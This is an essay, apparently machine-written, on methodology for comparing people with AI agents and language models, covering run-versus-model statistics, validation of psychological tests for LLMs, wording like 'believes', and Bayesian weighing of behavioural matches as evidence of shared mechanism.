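In a second game, rock-paper-scissors, Sohail and colleagues replaced the three choices with the letters J, Q and Z because language models have biases in the familiar version. The letters are a sensible precaution against learned associations, although a model might still recognise the rules.

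The study counted 2,099 language-model agents alongside 251 people, but the agents came from only four model families, and many were repeated runs of the same model. The error bars in Gong and colleagues' 2023 paper likewise came from 50 series given to one model, and the kitchen study counted many oven checks from one trained agent.

Repeated runs are fine for a claim about one model with one prompt, which is how Sohail and colleagues made many of their comparisons. They are a poor basis for a claim about language models in general. If m models each do k runs, the standard error of the overall average is

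SE = √(σ²_model/m + σ²_run/(mk)),

where σ_model is the standard deviation between models and σ_run is the standard deviation between runs of one model. Suppose these are 10 and 4 points, and four models do 500 runs each. The standard error is 5.0 points. Treating the 2,000 runs as independent participants would give about 0.24, which is 20 times too small. More runs would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only four models.

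### Human tests or tests made for machines

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares giving a human psychological test to a language model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero does not mean the robot is dead.

Their argument depends on how psychologists give test scores a meaning. A simple model of a questionnaire is

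X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i,

where X_i is the answer to question i, ξ is the trait that the test should measure, and ε_i is noise. The number α_i is the baseline answer, and λ_i is how strongly the trait affects the answer. Psychologists estimate α_i and λ_i from a large sample of people. If λ_i is close to zero for a language model, its answer reveals almost nothing about the trait, whatever the score.

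A fair comparison between people and models requires measurement invariance, which means that people and models with the same level of the trait have the same probability of giving each answer. Researchers can check part of this by estimating α_i and λ_i separately for each group. If the values differ, either the test works less well for one group or the trait is not the same in both.

A model can get a human-like average score on a personality questionnaire by agreeing with every statement, even if it lacks the trait being measured. Suppose it answers 4 out of 5 to both "I am talkative" and "I tend to be quiet". The second statement is scored in reverse, so the 4 becomes a 2 and the average is 3. In one reference sample, people's average scores on five personality traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so a 3 would look ordinary.

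Models can answer questionnaires inconsistently. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a study of three models that tended to agree with opposite statements. It also cites work in which paraphrasing the prompt gave the same model an almost opposite personality profile.

A model's answers to a personality questionnaire may not predict its behavior, even when the answers are stable. Han and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions made their answers more consistent and the relationships between traits more human-like. But when the researchers told models to be agreeable, the models described themselves as much more agreeable without becoming detectably more likely to give in to a user's opinion.

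Sühr and colleagues want researchers to develop tests specifically for AI. But their objection applies to human tests that nobody has validated again for machines, so researchers could answer it by doing that validation. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes how. Researchers check whether different versions of a test give similar results, whether scores on related tests agree as theory predicts, and whether the scores predict what a model does in realistic tasks. Human tests can fail these checks, and Sühr and colleagues cite evidence that tests of sexism, racism and morality did not transfer to language models because the scores did not match the models' behaviour.

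The case for replacing human tests is strongest for personality questionnaires and intelligence tests, whose scores are interpreted by comparison with a human population. It is weaker for experiments that change one condition and measure the effect, because they compare results between conditions rather than with human scores. These experiments still need validating. The 3-back task, for example, requires people to remember the letter from three places earlier, but a model may be comparing each letter with the one just before it (1-back). Checking which rule fits the model's answers, as Gong later did, can provide evidence for keeping the task.

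A test designed for machines still needs validation. The 2026 questionnaire was made for language models, yet there was a gap between how 25 models described themselves and how they behaved. A test with no human version also cannot show whether people and machines respond alike. For that comparison, it makes more sense to keep a human experiment and validate it again than to discard it.

### "Perceives" and "believes"

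Reports on agents often describe results in words that imply more than the experiment measured. Suppose an experiment records only that an agent goes to the oven after nine steps. Saying that the agent believes the soup is ready adds the claim that something inside it represents the soup as ready and caused it to go. "Believes" would be misleading for the kitchen agent without an LSTM, which just kept trying the oven.

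| Description | What the experiment may have measured | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent perceives that ten seconds have passed | It responds after about ten seconds | It still responds on time without a clock or another cue, when its speed or the number of steps changes |
| The agent believes that the soup is ready | It checks the oven | Changing its internal record of time also changes other actions that depend on the soup being ready |
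| The number game distracted the agent | It checked the oven later | An equally long task with the same movements but no number comparison delays it less |

A belief normally affects more than one action. Someone who thinks the soup is ready might go to the oven, fetch a bowl and call the guests. After training an agent to fetch a bowl just before the soup is ready, researchers could move its internal timing signal forward. If the agent then both fetched the bowl and checked the oven early, they would have a better case for saying it had a belief, at least in the limited sense of a state that guides several actions.

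*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* is a good example of careful wording. It notes that models' counting limits drop when a second task is added, but that this drop does not show whether the tasks draw on a shared resource or interfere in some other way.

Researchers can also define mental words too narrowly. Buckner describes critics who reserve "real" learning for those who can demonstrate it with formal definitions, as a mathematics student might in a proof. By that standard, children do not really learn to walk. Using a word such as "learns" or "remembers" for a machine is reasonable if researchers define the word and say what result would show that it does not apply.

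### A checklist for readers

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* collects published advice on such comparisons. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends giving people and algorithms the same trials and testing enough people who are new to the task. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, warn that a human point of view can distort how researchers interpret results. These questions draw on that advice and on the cases above:

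- Did people do the same task, with comparable instructions, examples and feedback?
- Do the mistakes fit the task that the machine was supposed to do, or an easier one?
- Could the training data contain the experiment, and did the researchers try new material?
- If the machine failed, could the answer format or a side demand such as counting explain it, and did removing that obstacle help?
- Does the result survive reasonable changes in wording?
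- How many separately trained models support the claim, regardless of the number of runs?
- If a score is supposed to measure a trait, does it predict behaviour?
- Could a simple habit, such as always giving the same answer, produce the same result?
- Do words such as "believes" describe something that the researchers tested?

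## What a matching pattern shows about mechanism

Suppose a comparison between people and an agent passes every check on that list, and the agent's results match the human ones. It is still an open question whether people and the agent produce those results in the same way. The tempting argument goes:

1. If the agent kept time as people do, it would respond late during a second task.
2. The agent responds late during a second task.
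3. Therefore, the agent keeps time as people do.

Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. The conclusion can be false even when the first two statements are true, because the agent might be late for another reason. Similarly, a smoky kitchen doesn't prove that the soup burned, even though burnt soup would fill it with smoke, because the smoke could have come from burnt toast.

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for this mistake in research that compares neural networks with brains. They rewrote published claims as formal arguments and found that many seemed to rely on the rule that if a model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, it does what humans do. They doubt that anyone would defend this rule if asked directly. The defensible rule is the converse, that if a model does what humans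 do, it should correlate with human data. A good correlation is therefore necessary, but not sufficient, for concluding that a model does what humans do.

They give the example of two clocks that look identical from outside, one clockwork and one digital. The time on either clock perfectly predicts the time on the other. But only the clockwork one needs winding, so it would be wrong to conclude from the match that the digital one does too.

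Guest and Martin also object that researchers treat a network's successes as evidence about how it works, but not its failures. For example, tiny changes to a photograph of a panda can make a network label it a gibbon. If a good match showed that a network sees as people do, a failure this strange should show that it doesn't. Researchers usually conclude instead that the network needs different training or a different design.

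This analysis shows that a match is not proof, but scientists rarely have proof. They often infer that the best available explanation of what they observe is true, an inference with the same invalid form, as Guest and Martin acknowledge. This inference can be reasonable when the other explanations are poor, so it is more useful to ask how much a particular match should change someone's mind.

### What "the same mechanism" means

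The answer depends on how much detail the word "mechanism" covers. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system:

- **Computational:** what problem the system solves, and why. A timing agent has to respond once a certain duration has passed.
- **Algorithmic:** what information the system represents and what steps it goes through. It might count pulses and compare the count with a remembered one.
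- **Implementation:** which physical parts carry out the steps, such as neurons in a person or chips in a computer.

Nobody expects to find neurons in an LSTM, so a claim that people and agents share a mechanism is normally about the algorithmic level.

Different mechanisms can perform the same function, which philosophers call multiple realisability. Whether two mechanisms count as different depends on how we describe them. Both of Guest and Martin's clocks count regular events, the swings of a wheel or pendulum in one and the vibrations of a crystal in the other. An hourglass tells the time without counting anything. The two clocks therefore share a counting mechanism but not a set of gears. A claim that people and an agent share a timing mechanism should be just as specific, for example that both build up a count until it reaches a remembered value.

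*Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) argues that studying the insides of two systems can help explain how each performs a function, even if they perform it in different ways. It rejects an assumption behind two earlier arguments. Some philosophers have argued that psychologists can ignore the brain if mental functions are multiply realisable, meaning that many mechanisms can perform the same one. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that multiple realisability must be false, because neuroscience clearly does help psychologists. Both arguments assume that neuroscience couldn't help if multiple realisability were true. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), which applies Guest and Martin's reasoning to language models, says that looking inside is a common way to find out whether two systems that behave alike also work alike.

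### How much a match should count

The strength of a match as evidence depends on how often it would occur without a shared mechanism. Bayes' rule puts this as

odds after = odds before × P(match | shared) / P(match | not shared),

where P(match | shared) is the probability of the match if the mechanism is shared.

Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that an agent shares a mechanism with people. One test checks only whether a second task makes the agent respond late. The researcher gives a late response a probability of 0.9 if the mechanism is shared and 0.6 if it is not, since poor training and other causes can also delay a response. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.5, so a late response raises the researcher's estimate from 20% to only 27%.

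Another test is whether the agent's coefficient of variation (CV) stays close to the human value over a wide range of durations. The researcher gives a match a probability of 0.6 if the mechanism is shared and 0.05 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 12, so a match raises the probability of a shared mechanism from 20% to 75%.

The same calculation is easier to follow with 100 imaginary agents, 20 of which share the human mechanism:

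| | Late during a second task | CV close to the human value |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with the human mechanism that show the pattern | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Other agents that show the pattern | 48 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
| Chance that an agent showing the pattern has the human mechanism | 18/66, or 27% | 12/16, or 75% |

The precise pattern is stronger evidence, even though fewer agents with the human mechanism show it, because agents without that mechanism very rarely do.

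These probabilities are made up, and in practice the 0.05 is the hardest to estimate. If the designers had adjusted the agent until its CV looked human, or if a language model had learned the published result from its training text, a match would be likely whatever the mechanism. With 0.5 in place of 0.05, the same precise match would raise the 20% to only 23%. Fitting one more result also gives little support to a model flexible enough to fit conflicting ones. Guest and Martin quote a similar warning from the psychologist Dominic Massaro, who pointed out in 1988 that a single neural network model could simulate results that implied mutually exclusive psychological processes.

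The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone who began at 5% would reach 39% after the precise match. They would still disagree with the first researcher, but both could agree that the evidence multiplied the odds by 12.

Several weak matches can add up to a strong case. Three independent patterns, each with a ratio of 1.5, would raise the 20% to 46%. But if poor training would produce all three, the second and third add little evidence beyond the first.

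### What makes a pattern diagnostic

Even a precise result is weak evidence for one explanation over another if both predict the same number. For example, clocks that work quite differently can all produce a bisection point at the geometric mean, so finding that result hardly helps to choose among them.

A better pattern would be precise, surprising and hard for the rivals to explain. The attentional-gate model of human timing offers one, because it predicts late responses when people produce an interval under load, but early ones when the load comes only while they take in an interval to reproduce. The sizes of the two errors are also linked. When the gate passes a fraction a of the pulses,

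(production / target) × (reproduction / target) = (1/a) × a = 1.

With 80% of the pulses, for example, the product is 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. An agent that was just slow or poorly trained would probably be late in both tasks, giving a product above 1. Errors that went in opposite directions and multiplied to about 1 at several levels of difficulty would be much better evidence that the agent has something like a gate than the late soup in the dual-task kitchen. They would not show that people have one.

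### Evidence that adds support

The table ranks other kinds of evidence researchers can collect, roughly from weakest to strongest, although a precise prediction about a new condition can be stronger evidence than a crude lesion.

| Evidence | What it helps to rule out | What it leaves open | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to untrained conditions | A separate memorised response for each training condition | Which general method the agent uses | The recurrent timing agent reproduced new intervals |
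| Human-like changes under new manipulations | A match limited to published or tuned conditions | Other mechanisms that react in the same way | GPT-3 stopped resembling people when the wording changed |
| Selective interference and double dissociation | General slowness or difficulty | How each separate process works | Memory search lengthens people's productions, but task switching does not |
| Lesions | Activity that carries information the agent does not use | Indirect effects of the damage | Removing time cells hurt LSTM agents no more than removing random units |
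| Changing a value inside the system | Most explanations in which that value plays no part | Whether people use the same kind of value | Shifting number representations changed a language model's answers |

In selective interference, one activity disrupts a task but a comparable activity does not. This is stronger evidence than a general slowdown, but the disruptive activity might just be harder. A double dissociation addresses this problem by also showing the reverse pattern. Some people with brain damage can reach for objects accurately but cannot identify them, while others can identify objects but reach for them badly. A difference in difficulty between the two tasks cannot explain both patterns, so the brain probably uses partly separate processes for them.

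An experimenter would look for one disturbance that affects an agent's timing but not its number comparisons, and another that does the opposite. Finding both would show that the agent has partly separate processes for the two tasks. It would be evidence that the agent resembles people only if the same kinds of disturbance had the same effects on people.

Changing a value inside a system is the most direct test of whether the system uses it. Before collecting data for a study of magnitudes in language models, Cacioli specified what would count against each part of the study. If shifting the number representations had no effect on the answers, the logarithmic spacing would be a by-product that the model did not use. In Llama, the shift had little effect in the layers where the spacing was clearest, so anyone choosing layers by how well they matched the human pattern would have picked the wrong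 ones.

Even a causal link between a brain and a network can be hard to interpret. Sexton and Love (2022) replaced the activity in one layer of an image-recognition network with recorded brain activity, after a linear conversion. The network still recognised objects better than chance, which they took as evidence of similar representations. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, point out that the network's accuracy fell from about 80% to under 10% in one experiment and from about 58% to under 2% in another. The conversion might also have turned information about shape in the brain into information about texture in the network. The brain activity would then affect the network's answers even though the two systems represented objects differently.

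### The dispute over vision benchmarks

Sexton and Love's experiment is part of a larger dispute about vision. Bowers and colleagues challenged the common claim that image-recognition networks are the best models of how people recognise objects. Much of the support for that claim came from benchmarks such as Brain-Score, which rates networks by how well they predict the behaviour and brain activity of people and macaque monkeys. One experiment in Brain-Score compared photographs with line drawings to find out how much people and networks rely on shape, but the score does not show that comparison because it averages over many images.

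A network can score well on such a measure by using a shortcut. Researchers added small patches of pixels to photographs so that each patch's position indicated the object's category. Networks learned to classify the images by the patches instead of the objects. For some arrangements of the patches, these networks matched the pattern of distances in the monkeys' brain activity about as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs. A high score is therefore possible without brain-like vision, but the experiment does not show that leading networks got their scores this way, because the match depended on where the researchers put the patches.

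A more ordinary shortcut is to rely on texture. When a picture has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, people say "cat", but many networks of the time classified it as an elephant. Shape and texture go together in ordinary photographs, so a network that uses texture can predict brain activity that reflects shape. Testing which of the two a network uses therefore takes altered pictures like this one, because a benchmark of ordinary photographs can't separate them.

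The rankings were also unstable. One network ranked in the top 10 on one set of recordings from the primary visual cortex and outside the top 110 on another. Bowers and colleagues see similar problems in comparisons between language models and brains. One study reported that language models predicted nearly 100% of the explainable variation in brain responses to sentences. But in three of its four datasets, only 4% to 10% of the variation was explainable, and the models also predicted activity outside the brain's language areas.

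Their remedy is to compare models with the results of controlled experiments, especially severe tests, which a model would probably fail if it were wrong in some relevant way. They also want models to account for many findings at once, because many explanations usually fit one result but far fewer fit a large set.

In one of the replies published alongside the article, James DiCarlo and colleagues, who contribute to Brain-Score, objected that the critics had no better model to offer. They argued that theories of a single visual effect cover almost none of the images that people can see. They were also turning the controlled experiments into new benchmarks, and on one test of shape perception, some networks had already matched people as closely as the noise in the human data allowed. Bowers and colleagues welcomed the benchmarks but warned that the benchmarks would have to measure the effect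 of each manipulation, because another overall score would hide it.

Tal Golan and colleagues described neural networks as a language for expressing hypotheses. A large enough network can carry out almost any process, so the failure of one network does not refute the whole approach. They see each failure as a reason to build a better network, in line with *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2023). This is a good defence of using networks, but if some network can match almost any pattern, a match supports only the specific hypothesis that the network expresses, and researchers have to say what that hypothesis is.

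Others disagreed about the direction of progress. Felix Wichmann and colleagues noted that some newer networks favour shape over texture much as people do, so a list of failures may soon be out of date. They also argued that an explanation that makes no predictions cannot be trusted. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) valued the networks' generality, which lets researchers study individual effects within one framework. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, were less optimistic about current networks, noting that those best at recognising objects had recently begun to do worse on Brain-Score.

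Bowers and colleagues responded that they did not want to abandon neural networks, but objected to treating good predictions as evidence of similar processing. That objection seems right. The replies give good reasons to keep building and testing networks, but they do not show that a high average score can rule out a shortcut.

### Similar demands, similar behaviour

A match can still help to explain human behaviour when the mechanisms differ. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both have to move quickly through water, although one is a fish and the other a mammal. People and agents may likewise behave alike because they face similar demands. The match then helps to explain why the behaviour arises, at Marr's computational level, but not which mechanism produces it in people.

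Deverett and colleagues suggest that their agent that kept time with its gaze and rats that keep time by moving may have reached similar solutions because they share computational constraints. But the recurrent agent learned the same task with an internal counter, so the task did not require either solution.

Cacioli uses the difference between brains and transformers to test whether logarithmic spacing requires neurons' limits on energy and firing rate. Transformers don't have these limits but still show the spacing, so the limits may not be necessary.

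Researchers can test whether a demand produces a pattern by training some networks with that demand and others without it. De Vries and colleagues, who also replied to the vision article, found that a network trained to recognise objects divided colours into categories much like human ones, while a network trained to classify scenes did not. They concluded that learning about objects may shape human colour categories. But Bowers and colleagues noticed that an untrained network had also shown some of the effect, which weakens that conclusion.

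Turning a picture upside down makes faces much harder for people to recognise, but affects other objects less. Galit Yovel and Naphtali Abudharam argued that networks could reveal what experience produces this effect, because researchers can control everything a network sees, which they cannot do with a child. In networks trained on equal numbers of face and bird pictures, turning the pictures upside down affected both about equally. This fits the idea that the effect comes from expertise, but it conflicts with most human studies, in which even experts on another category show a larger effect for faces. Yovel and colleagues suggest that birdwatchers are still more expert at faces than at birds, which researchers would need to test.

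If a task's demands alone tend to produce a pattern, a match between people and an agent is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism, because agents with quite different mechanisms will often show the pattern too. For example, when people judge durations, their judgments shift toward the average duration. This shift improves accuracy, so an agent that learns to keep its errors small may also develop it, whatever it uses to keep time.

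Someone who only wants to predict people may not need to know why a model matches them, as long as conditions stay the same. When conditions change, a model that matches people for the wrong reasons can fail, just as a digital clock stops being a good guide to a clockwork clock that nobody has wound. Centaur, for instance, could mispredict people wherever human memory limits affect what they do. A household robot that uses a model to predict when a cook will return to the oven should therefore be tested with tired, hurried and distracted cooks if it will work with them.

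### When the patterns differ

A mismatch seems to allow a clearer conclusion than a match, because it rules out a shared mechanism if that mechanism would have produced the missing pattern. This argument, modus tollens, is logically valid, and *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* recommends using it on the failures of language models. In practice, the condition is rarely certain to hold in an agent whose other parts differ from a person's.

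With the earlier probabilities, if the agent is not late during a second task, the chance of a shared mechanism falls from 20% to 6%, because nearly all agents with the human mechanism would have been late. If its CV differs from the human value, the chance falls only to 10%, because many agents with the human mechanism would also differ. Failing the simple lateness test is therefore more informative than failing the more precise CV test, although the CV test is more informative when the agent passes.

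A person and an AI agent can follow the same rule but respond differently because one has noisier impressions. Under the Bayesian model, someone whose past intervals averaged 1.0 second might respond after 1.1 seconds to an interval that seemed to last 1.2. An agent that follows the same rule with a tenth of the noise in its impressions should respond after about 1.198 seconds, and would seem to have no pull toward the average. Researchers could check by making the agent's impressions noisier, which should make the pull visible if the agent follows the rule. A difference in noise may also explain why a language model can space numbers logarithmically without showing human-like scatter.

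Whether an agent matches people can also depend on how its time steps are converted to seconds. For durations around a second, people's CV falls as the target gets longer, but for longer durations it stays fairly constant. The CV of one Chronocooked agent fell between 4 and 24 steps. This resembles people if a step corresponds to 50 milliseconds but not if it corresponds to a second, and nothing in the game determines which conversion is right. Testing the agent on much longer targets would help, because its CV should eventually level off if its noise has the same structure as people's.

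Different incentives can also produce a mismatch. The kitchen agents could check the oven early without penalty, while a person in a timing experiment gets one response and knows that the experimenter wants it to be on time. Agents and people may behave alike if the agents are penalized for early checks.

These explanations can become the excuses that Guest and Martin complain about if researchers raise them only after a failure. If one of them is right, the mismatch should shrink when researchers equalise the noise, scale or incentives. If the mismatch does not shrink, the case against a shared mechanism becomes stronger.

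A reversed effect is harder to explain away than a larger or smaller one, because noise, scale and incentives can change an effect's size but are less likely to reverse which of two activities interferes with timing. Schweickert, Fortin and their colleagues found that memory search delayed people's responses and task switching did not. If an agent showed the opposite pattern, that would be good evidence that its timing depends on different processes.
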